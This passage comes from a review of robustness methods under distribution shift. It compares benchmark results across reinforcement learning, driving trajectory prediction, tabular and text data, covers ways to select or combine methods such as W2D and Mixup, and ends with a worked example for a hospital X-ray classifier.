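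Combined shifts lowered scores more than any of the individual shifts in them. Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, the strongest offline method, under several shifts at once, and both scored less than half of what they did without any shift. Changed dynamics were the most harmful shift both for a hopping robot and on a task of pushing an object to a target, but the second most harmful shift differed. For the hopping robot it was delays, which reduced the score by about two thirds because a late correction ends in a fall. On the pushing task it was moving the target, which reduced the score by about a quarter.

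The best method can also depend on how success is defined. In another test, a robot arm had to open a drawer under physical conditions outside the training range. DR-PPO, another version of domain randomization, matched the 99.6% success rate of SPiDR-PPO, which adds a penalty for actions whose safety is uncertain. But SPiDR-PPO kept the strain on the arm's joints within the permitted budget in 84% of episodes, while DR-PPO exceeded the budget in every episode.

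A final experiment tested one model, a large network that controls two robot arms from camera images and instructions, on putting a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the heaviest blur. A brightness change that altered the images seven times as much as the blur barely reduced its performance. Saxena and colleagues found a similar pattern in vision-language models.

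### Colour, camera and road layout in RL-ViGen

RL-ViGen is a 2023 benchmark for agents that learn from camera images. Its creators tested trained agents under visual changes absent from training and found no method that was best across all tasks and types of change. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues sorted the published results by which part of the agent's interaction with its environment had changed. They classified new colours as changes to the starting state, moving backgrounds and lights as changes to the dynamics, and a new camera position as a change to the observations.

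The table shows success rates in per cent for a simulated robot hand under the harder version of each change. PIE-G uses image features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and SGQN trains the agent to focus on the parts of the image that matter for its decisions. SRM and SVEA are augmentation methods.

| Method | Training conditions | New colours | Moving background and light | New camera view |
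|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 56 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 51 |
| SRM | 67 | 37 | 34 | 13 |
| SVEA | 51 | 23 | 20 | 9.9 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 1.2 | 22 |

In visual reinforcement learning, the ranking of methods also depends on the type of shift. PIE-G beat SGQN by 28 points on new colours but lost to it by 35 on a new camera view. VRL3 never succeeded with the new colours and CURL scored only 0.6%, but both beat PIE-G on the new camera view, where CURL scored 23%. Hendrycks and colleagues found something similar in photographs, where methods that helped with changes of style did little for most changes of viewpoint.

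The reversal appeared only under strong shifts. With milder changes, PIE-G and SGQN scored within three points of each other on both colours (65% and 62%) and camera view (71% and 73%), so a benchmark with only the milder versions would have shown little difference between them.

Rankings also changed within a single category of shift. Wibowo and colleagues count both weather and road layout as changes to the starting state, but different methods did best on each in a driving simulator. SVEA scored 98 in slightly altered weather, the best of seven methods, but 3.3 on new road layouts. DrQ, a simpler method, had the best score on new layouts, 16, but scored only 32 in the altered weather. Knowing the category would therefore not have been enough to choose between the two methods, although a score of 16 is too low for DrQ's win to be of much practical use.

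On one shift, no method helped much. When agents trained with one model of robot arm had to control two others, all seven methods lost between 75% and 84% of their training score.

Wibowo and colleagues estimated the training scores by reading them off published curves, so the percentage losses are approximate. The test scores come directly from the benchmark, and the reversals do not depend on the estimates.

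They also tested three standard algorithms in a small grid world. After 250 episodes, they changed one part of the interaction and let the agents keep learning. When the obstacles began to move, DQN recovered almost completely, but this change reduced PPO's performance more than any other. When the agent's view of the grid shifted by one cell, DQN's performance dropped sharply and PPO's only slightly. None of the three algorithms is a robustness method, and the experiment measured recovery through further learning, which most of the image studies did not allow.

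### Predicting the paths of road users

A self-driving car has to predict where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will go. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, divided about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo in three ways, each time keeping one kind of scene out of training:

- *Background agents*: the test scenes had the most road users irrelevant to the car, and the researchers deleted these, which should leave the predictions unchanged.
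- *Safety*: the test scenes demanded the most care from the car, for instance because other vehicles crossed its path.
- *Road layout*: the test scenes had unfamiliar road networks, mostly long, straight corridors.

They compared four transformer networks with a naive model that sees only the car's own past path. The quality score for each shift is

$$r = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m} \sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{naive}}_{\text{seen}}}{m_{\text{seen}}} \cdot \frac{m^{\text{naive}}_{\text{unseen}}}{m_{\text{unseen}}}}$$

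where m runs over five error measures, "seen" refers to scenes like the training data and "unseen" to the shifted ones. A score of 2 means roughly half the naive model's error. Stability replaces the naive model with the same network trained on a random division of the scenes, so a score below 1 means that the shift made it worse.

| Network | Quality: background agents | Quality: safety | Quality: road layout | Average stability |
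|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 3.10 | 3.26 | 2.02 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.46 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.51 | 2.36 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.85 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 0.97 |

Wayformer had the best quality on two shifts and AutoBot on the third, road layouts. This change of winner is weak evidence because it depends on one of the five measures, collisions with other road users. AutoBot's predicted paths rarely collided, while Wayformer's were closer to the true paths on average. Without the collision measure, Wayformer would also lead on road layouts, by 2.30 to 1.94 (calculated from the published errors). Navarro and colleagues also trained each network only once per shift, so a lead as small as 2.10 to 2.02 could be chance.

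The disagreement between quality and stability is larger. AutoBot came second on average quality but last on stability, and the naive model predicted worst but was the most stable. Adversarial training similarly shrank the gap on ImageNet-R while increasing the errors. All four networks are architectures for the same task, and none includes a method designed for robustness, so the study provides no evidence on whether such methods transfer from one shift to another.

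### Tabular data and text

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, such as whether a patient will return to hospital or a borrower will repay a loan. Each task has only one shift. No method consistently beat well-tuned ensembles of decision trees, the usual choice for such data. The methods designed for robustness, including GroupDRO, IRM and DANN, tended to narrow the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy by lowering in-distribution accuracy. But these methods ran on a plain neural network, which may partly explain why they did worse than the trees.

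*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, a text benchmark with five tasks and twenty datasets, and compared five robustness methods with plain fine-tuning of a pretrained language model. Some methods helped slightly in some cases, but none gave a significant improvement overall. *SAFT* (2024), however, reports that a method that fine-tunes only a small share of the network's weights scores consistently higher than plain fine-tuning on BOSS's shifted data. In SubpopBench, which includes text and clinical notes as well as images, the gains depended on the type of shift.

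### Thinner evidence and different yardsticks

No study outside vision matches the design of Wiles and colleagues, who tested many methods on several shifts built from each dataset. RobustRLlib comes closest, but it tests observations, actions, dynamics and delays separately on only one simulated robot. It isolates misleading cues, the nearest equivalent of a spurious correlation, in just one door-opening task for online methods.

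The types of shift do not correspond well either. Wiles and colleagues define shifts by how often attributes occur, while the reinforcement-learning studies define them by where a change enters the loop between agent and environment. A new viewing angle is an unseen-attribute shift under the first scheme and an observation shift under the second. A shift in dynamics has no counterpart in still photographs.

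There is also no common scale for the severity of shifts. In published results that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed, random noise of the same numerical size reduced a simulated running robot's score by 84% when added to its observations and by 34% when added to its actions. Equal numbers may not be equally large disturbances, so this does not show that the robot is more robust to action shifts in general.

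The choice of test data also affects the results. A language model that Yuan and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews was right on 90.9% of new Amazon reviews, 92.7% of film reviews from IMDb and 47.4% of the sentences in DynaSent, a dataset written partly to fool such models. A robustness method therefore had no loss to recover on IMDb. Yuan and colleagues deliberately favoured datasets that caused large losses, and Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which strong baselines lost accuracy. Many earlier text studies used easier pairs of training and test sets. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) lists 14 such pairs on which a fine-tuned model with over 90% accuracy on unshifted data also did well on the shifted data.

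Reinforcement learning also has simulators that can produce unlimited experience with altered gravity or weaker motors, so a method like domain randomization can train directly on the kind of shift it will face. Most other fields lack this resource. A hospital, for example, cannot generate data on patients from a population it has never treated. The gains in reinforcement learning may therefore be a poor guide to what robustness methods can achieve with a fixed dataset, and the smaller gains of the offline methods in RobustRLlib are consistent with that.

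## Can the right method be chosen in advance, or several combined?

Choosing a method in advance can work if the user knows something about the coming shift or has validation data that resemble it, but the training data alone are not enough to identify the best method. Combining methods can lower errors further, but finding a good combination also seems to require validation data from shifted conditions. In one comparison without such data, an automatic search for the best combination did worse than using one good method throughout.

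### Four tips from the 19-method comparison

Wiles and colleagues drew four practical tips from their results:

- Try simple augmentation first if it can imitate how images vary in the attribute that will shift.
- If that does not help, train a generative model to change the attribute, as CycleGAN does.
- Use pretraining, which often helps a lot, though not on every dataset.
- Expect limited gains, if any, from more complex approaches such as domain-generalization algorithms.

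The first tip is hard to follow without knowing which attribute will shift. Even with that knowledge, Wiles and colleagues say, how to pick the augmentations without trying every combination is an open question. They conclude that nobody can decide on the best method "given only the dataset".

A cleverer analysis of the training set would not solve this, as the earlier results on noise training show. Suppose two people have the same training photographs, but one expects noisy cameras and the other expects fog. Training with noise would help the first person and hurt the second. A rule that uses only the training photographs has to select the same method for both people, so it will be wrong for one of them. Wiles and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating on cases where something is known about the shift.

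### Measuring the shift first

Ye and colleagues suggest estimating a dataset's diversity shift and correlation shift, then choosing an algorithm that does well on the larger one. In their results, that would mean RSC for diversity shift and VREx for correlation shift.

The estimate needs labelled samples of equal size from the training and test distributions, and someone preparing for an unknown shift is unlikely to have the test samples. Anyone with that many labelled test images could use them to compare the algorithms directly, or add them to the training set. The estimate is more useful to someone who has data from a past shift and expects a similar one.

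Ye and colleagues did not test whether choosing this way works, which would require measuring the shift on new datasets, picking an algorithm for each, and comparing the results with ERM. The closest evidence is mixed. On ImageNetV2, the measured shift would have been a good reason to avoid RSC, but ERM still came first in a test that did not include VREx or GroupDRO. On DomainNet, the measurement would have favoured three algorithms that all did worse than ERM. Ye and colleagues treat the measurement only as a sign that some algorithms are more likely than others to do well.

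*Explore and Exploit the Diverse Knowledge in Model Zoo for Domain Generalization* (2023) estimates both shifts between pairs of available domains, so it does not need test data. But the new domain may differ from those in another way. For example, three known hospitals might differ only in how they stain tissue, while a fourth also has older patients.

### Choosing by similarity to earlier tasks

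Another option is to use whatever worked on the most similar earlier task. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that benchmarks for spurious correlations often disagree. In the results of Yang and colleagues, last-layer retraining (DFR) was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, another set of photographs. Bell and colleagues advise against averaging such results. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark closest to the user's own task, where closeness depends on

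$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{ERM model})}$$

The reweighted model is the same network as the ERM model, trained with more weight on rare groups. A high K means reweighting helps the worst group a lot, so the spurious correlation is probably a main cause of the errors. If K is near or below zero, the errors probably have another cause.

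For most of the benchmarks they analysed, Bell and colleagues found that results for the methods agreed more closely with those from benchmarks with a similar K. But the best method can still differ between benchmarks with a similar K. Waterbirds and Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, both have a K of 1.32, and the X-ray dataset CheXpert has a K of 1.35. The best method was LISA, which blends pairs of images, on Waterbirds; simple reweighting on Citybirds; and a class-balanced loss on CheXpert.

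Jiang and Teney trained a small network to predict which of five algorithms will come within five points of the lowest worst-group error on a given task. Its inputs are the size of the training set, the number of input dimensions, the strength of the spurious correlation, the imbalance in labels and in attributes, and how easy the misleading attribute is to detect. They trained it on hundreds of small tasks for which the results of all five algorithms were known.

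Training on tasks from CelebA also helped on photographs of cats and dogs. With a ResNet18, the selector's choices gave a worst-group error of 39.0%, compared with 40.1% for the best single algorithm and 36.4% for a perfect choice. A decision tree did almost as well and gave readable rules:

- For mild shifts, use ERM or oversampling.
- For severe shifts with enough data, use undersampling or GroupDRO.
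- For severe shifts with little data, use logit adjustment.

This selector works from the training data alone, which seems to contradict Wiles and colleagues, but Jiang and Teney fix the goal in advance. They want low error on the worst combination of label and attribute, and they assume the training set shows which combinations matter. The selector therefore cannot help with fog, a new country or any other change missing from the training set. It also covers only two labels and two attribute values at a time, and Jiang and Teney have not yet tested it on real-world collections such as *WILDS*.

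### Hard features and hard examples together

If one method helps with diversity shift and another with correlation shift, using both might cover both. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and Their Integrated Effect*, tried this with the ideas behind RSC and VREx. Their method, W2D, mutes the features the network relies on most and gives more weight to examples with high losses:

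$$\min_{\varphi,\,c}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{m,\,w_i}\; w_i\,\ell\big(c(m \odot \varphi(x_i)), y_i\big), \qquad \sum_{i} w_i = 1$$

As before, φ extracts the features and c turns them into a label. The mask m sets some features to zero, and w_i is the weight of example i. In practice, W2D keeps only the highest-loss 10% to 50% of each batch, applies RSC to these examples, and updates the network. For the last part of training, it uses whole batches so that the network also learns from easy examples.

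The table shows accuracy in per cent with training-domain validation.

| Dataset | ERM | Hard features only (RSC) | Hard examples only | Both (W2D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.5 | 82.8 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| Office-Home | 63.3 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 63.5 |
| Terra Incognita | 42.6 | 43.6 | 42.9 | 44.5 |
| CelebA | 86.3 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 86.5 |

The combination, W2D, did best on all four datasets, beating ERM by 1.9 points on two of them and by 0.2 on the other two. Under Ye and colleagues' scoring system, it got +3 for diversity shift, higher than any of the earlier algorithms, and +1 for correlation shift. Huang and colleagues describe it as the only algorithm that consistently beats ERM on both types of shift.

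The evidence that W2D helps with correlation shift is very weak. The +1 comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where W2D scored 31.0%, just above the top of ERM's error range (30.8%) and well below the 50% expected from guessing. On NICO, W2D was 0.2 points below ERM, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it has no statistically significant advantage on CelebA or NICO. W2D is therefore a modest improvement for diversity shift, but whether it helps with realistic correlation shift is still uncertain.

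A modified version scored 70.8% on Colored MNIST, averaged over three test domains, compared with 51.5% for ERM. Like JTT, it briefly trains a first classifier and uses its errors to find hard examples. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to an unusual feature of the dataset, which is that the training images with misleading colours closely resemble the test images.

### One framework for many methods

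Hanselle and colleagues describe robustness methods by three design choices, which makes it easier to see which ones can work together:

- The *reference distribution* is the data that training starts from. It can be the original training set or an altered version.
- The *ambiguity set* contains the other distributions that the method considers possible.
- The *disambiguation principle* turns this set into a single training loss, for example by taking the worst case.

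The general objective is

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_{h}\; \Phi\,\big\{\, R_Q(h) \;:\; Q \in \mathcal{U}(P_{\text{ref}}) \,\big\}$$

where R_Q(h) is the expected loss of the classifier h on distribution Q, P_ref is the reference distribution, 𝒰 is the ambiguity set and Φ is the disambiguation principle. Different choices give familiar methods.

| Method | Reference distribution | Ambiguity set | Principle |
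|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Training set | Only the reference | None needed |
| Mixup | Blended pairs of examples, with blended labels | Only the reference | None needed |
| Label smoothing | Training set with less certain labels | Only the reference | None needed |
| GroupDRO | Training set | Other mixtures of the groups | Worst case |
| Wasserstein DRO (W-DRO) | Training set | Slightly altered inputs | Worst case |
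| Label relaxation | Training set | Slightly altered labels | Best case |

Training for the best case can be sensible when some labels may be wrong, because the network then does not have to fit every label. Hanselle and colleagues implement W-DRO as a form of adversarial training.

#### Why Mixup can add nothing

Two methods that look different can produce the same classifier. Hanselle and colleagues prove this for Mixup and label smoothing in linear least squares, where the labels are −1 and +1, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the loss is the squared error.

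Let r_i be the label of example i minus its score. If Mixup blends examples i and j in the proportions λ and 1 − λ, the error on the blend is λr_i + (1 − λ)r_j, because the score is linear. Averaging the squared error over all pairs and values of λ gives

$$R_{\text{Mixup}} = (1 - 2c)\,R_{\text{ERM}} + 2c\,\bar{r}^{\,2}$$

where c is the average of λ(1 − λ), which is below ½, and r̄ is the average error. The ERM solution minimizes the first term. Because the score includes a constant, this solution also has an average error of zero, so it minimizes the second term too. Mixup therefore has the same solution as ERM.

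Label smoothing with strength α multiplies every label by 1 − α, so the least-squares solution is 1 − α times that of ERM. Adding Mixup does not change this solution. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number does not change their signs, so neither method changes any predicted class in this setting.

The result does not extend to neural networks. Hanselle and colleagues give a small counterexample with inputs −1, 0 and 1, labels 1, 0 and 1, and a model that uses the square of the input. ERM fits all three points perfectly. But averaging the first and last points, as Mixup can do, gives an input of 0 with a label of 1. This contradicts the middle point, so Mixup leads to a different solution. Whether two methods are redundant depends on the model and the loss, and finding out in practice requires testing.

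### What the combinations gained

Hanselle and colleagues studied two shifts. In the first, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 19 simulated corruptions. In the second, they used HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired chatbot replies in which people marked the one they preferred. They trained a small network on comparisons of helpfulness, then tested whether it could predict which reply people preferred in comparisons of harmlessness.

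They tested each method alone and in combination, with the same number of settings for every combination. Input noise adds random noise to the training examples, and loss tilting gives more or less weight to examples with high losses. The table shows error rates in per cent. For single methods, they used the validation data only to choose the settings. In the last two rows, they also used it to choose the method or combination.

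| Method | Corruptions, validated on clean images | Corruptions, validated on other corruptions | Harmlessness, validated on helpfulness | Harmlessness, validated on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1 | 25.1 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Input noise | 25.0 | 22.4 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Mixup | 23.0 | 22.1 | 46.1 | 40.0 |
| W-DRO | 19.5 | 16.7 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| Loss tilting | 26.0 | 25.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
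| Label smoothing | 25.8 | 25.3 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Selected single method | 24.4 | 16.7 | 48.0 | 38.6 |
| Selected combination | 24.0 | 14.8 | 47.4 | 32.1 |

W-DRO did best on corruptions and input noise did best on harmlessness, so no method was best on both tasks. W-DRO was still fairly consistent, coming within 1.3 points of the leader on harmlessness and well ahead of ERM on both tasks. Averaged over all combinations, adding W-DRO lowered the error on 15 of the 19 corruptions but raised it by 6.2 points on contrast changes and 2.6 points on fog, the same two on which noise training did badly.

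When shifted validation data was used for selection, the selected combination beat the selected single method by 1.9 points on corruptions and 6.5 points on harmlessness. The 6.5-point gain required labelled harmlessness comparisons, which a user facing an unknown shift would not have.

With ordinary validation data, the combinations gained less than a point, and the search selected poor ones. W-DRO alone would have given an error of 19.5% on corruptions, compared with 24.0% for the selected combination. On HH-RLHF, no method at any strength had a lower validation loss than ERM on the helpfulness data, so those data did not indicate which method would help with harmlessness.

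The validation corruptions did not have to match the test corruptions. When Hanselle and colleagues used blur, weather and digital corruptions to choose a combination for noisy images, the average error was 21.5%, compared with 44.7% when they used clean images. Validation on the other groups of corruptions gave a lower error than validation on clean images in 10 of 12 cases, which covered four groups and three repetitions. Mild corruptions were also useful for choosing a combination for severe ones.

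Testing methods one at a time can miss one that helps in combination. In one set of runs, label smoothing alone had a slightly higher error than ERM (25.1% against 24.8%), but adding it to Mixup and W-DRO lowered the error from 18.1% to 15.7%, the lowest of all 32 combinations. Using all five methods gave 16.3%, so more methods were not always better. Hanselle and colleagues had set the methods' strengths within each combination using clean images, which suggests that choosing the methods was harder than tuning them.

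A third experiment, on Waterbirds, varied how strongly training favours the worst group, from ERM to GroupDRO. Worst-group accuracy was 76.6% for ERM, 79.7% for this version of GroupDRO and 82.4% for the best setting in between. The difference between GroupDRO and the best setting could be due to chance. The experiment did not test combinations with other methods.

### A worked example: a new scanner and a rare patient group

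Suppose a hospital has trained a pneumonia classifier on 20,000 chest X-rays from three scanners. The hospital is about to install a fourth scanner and expects to treat more children. Only 200 of the training images show children, and 30 of those children have pneumonia.

The new scanner is an unseen-attribute shift, and the change in patients is a low-data drift. There may also be a spurious correlation, for example if one scanner serves the intensive care unit and its images show pneumonia more often. Bell and colleagues mention earlier research in which X-ray classifiers relied on traces of the scanner and then failed at new hospitals. Kaur and colleagues point out that the type of shift for each attribute is often known or possible to infer, so the hospital can start by considering scanner and age separately.

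The evidence supports these tests:

1. Count the images for every combination of scanner, age group and diagnosis. This shows whether the scanner predicts the diagnosis and whether any combination is missing.
2. Leave out one scanner at a time, train on the other two, and test on the missing one. This imitates the arrival of a new scanner better than a random validation set does.
3. Measure accuracy separately for children with and without pneumonia, including on the missing scanner, because a method that handles each shift alone may fail when they occur together.
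4. Label some images from the new scanner before relying on the classifier there.

The hospital can then compare a few candidates, starting with a well-trained baseline.

| Candidate | Evidence for it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| ERM with longer training | Raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert X-rays from 41.7% to 75.6%, with stronger augmentation | Does not target the new scanner |
| Pretraining | Raised accuracy on tissue from a new hospital by 10.9 points in the study by Jeon and colleagues | Did not help on the same dataset in the study by Wiles and colleagues |
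| Augmentation that imitates scanner differences | Among the best methods on tissue from a new hospital | Colour changes lowered accuracy there, so each operation needs its own test |
| DANN, with scanners as domains | Also among the best on tissue from a new hospital | Conflicts with the task if pneumonia is more common on some scanners |
| Reweighting or last-layer retraining | Large gains on CheXpert, where some diagnoses are also rare | No gain on MIMIC-CXR, another set of X-rays, and only 30 children with pneumonia |

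The hospital could also reasonably try combining augmentation for the scanner with reweighting for the children, since the two address different problems. None of the studies tested this combination on X-rays, so the hospital should compare it with each method alone. If a method or combination improves average performance but misses more pneumonia cases in children than ERM does, the hospital has a good reason to reject it.

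The small number of children makes these tests imprecise. If the 30 children with pneumonia are evenly spread over the scanners, each scanner has only ten, so one image changes its detection rate by ten points. Even with all 30 together, a detection rate of 80% has a standard error of about seven points, so the hospital could not reliably detect a five-point difference between two methods. Collecting more X-rays of children would improve both the training and the comparison, and would probably help more than trying further methods.
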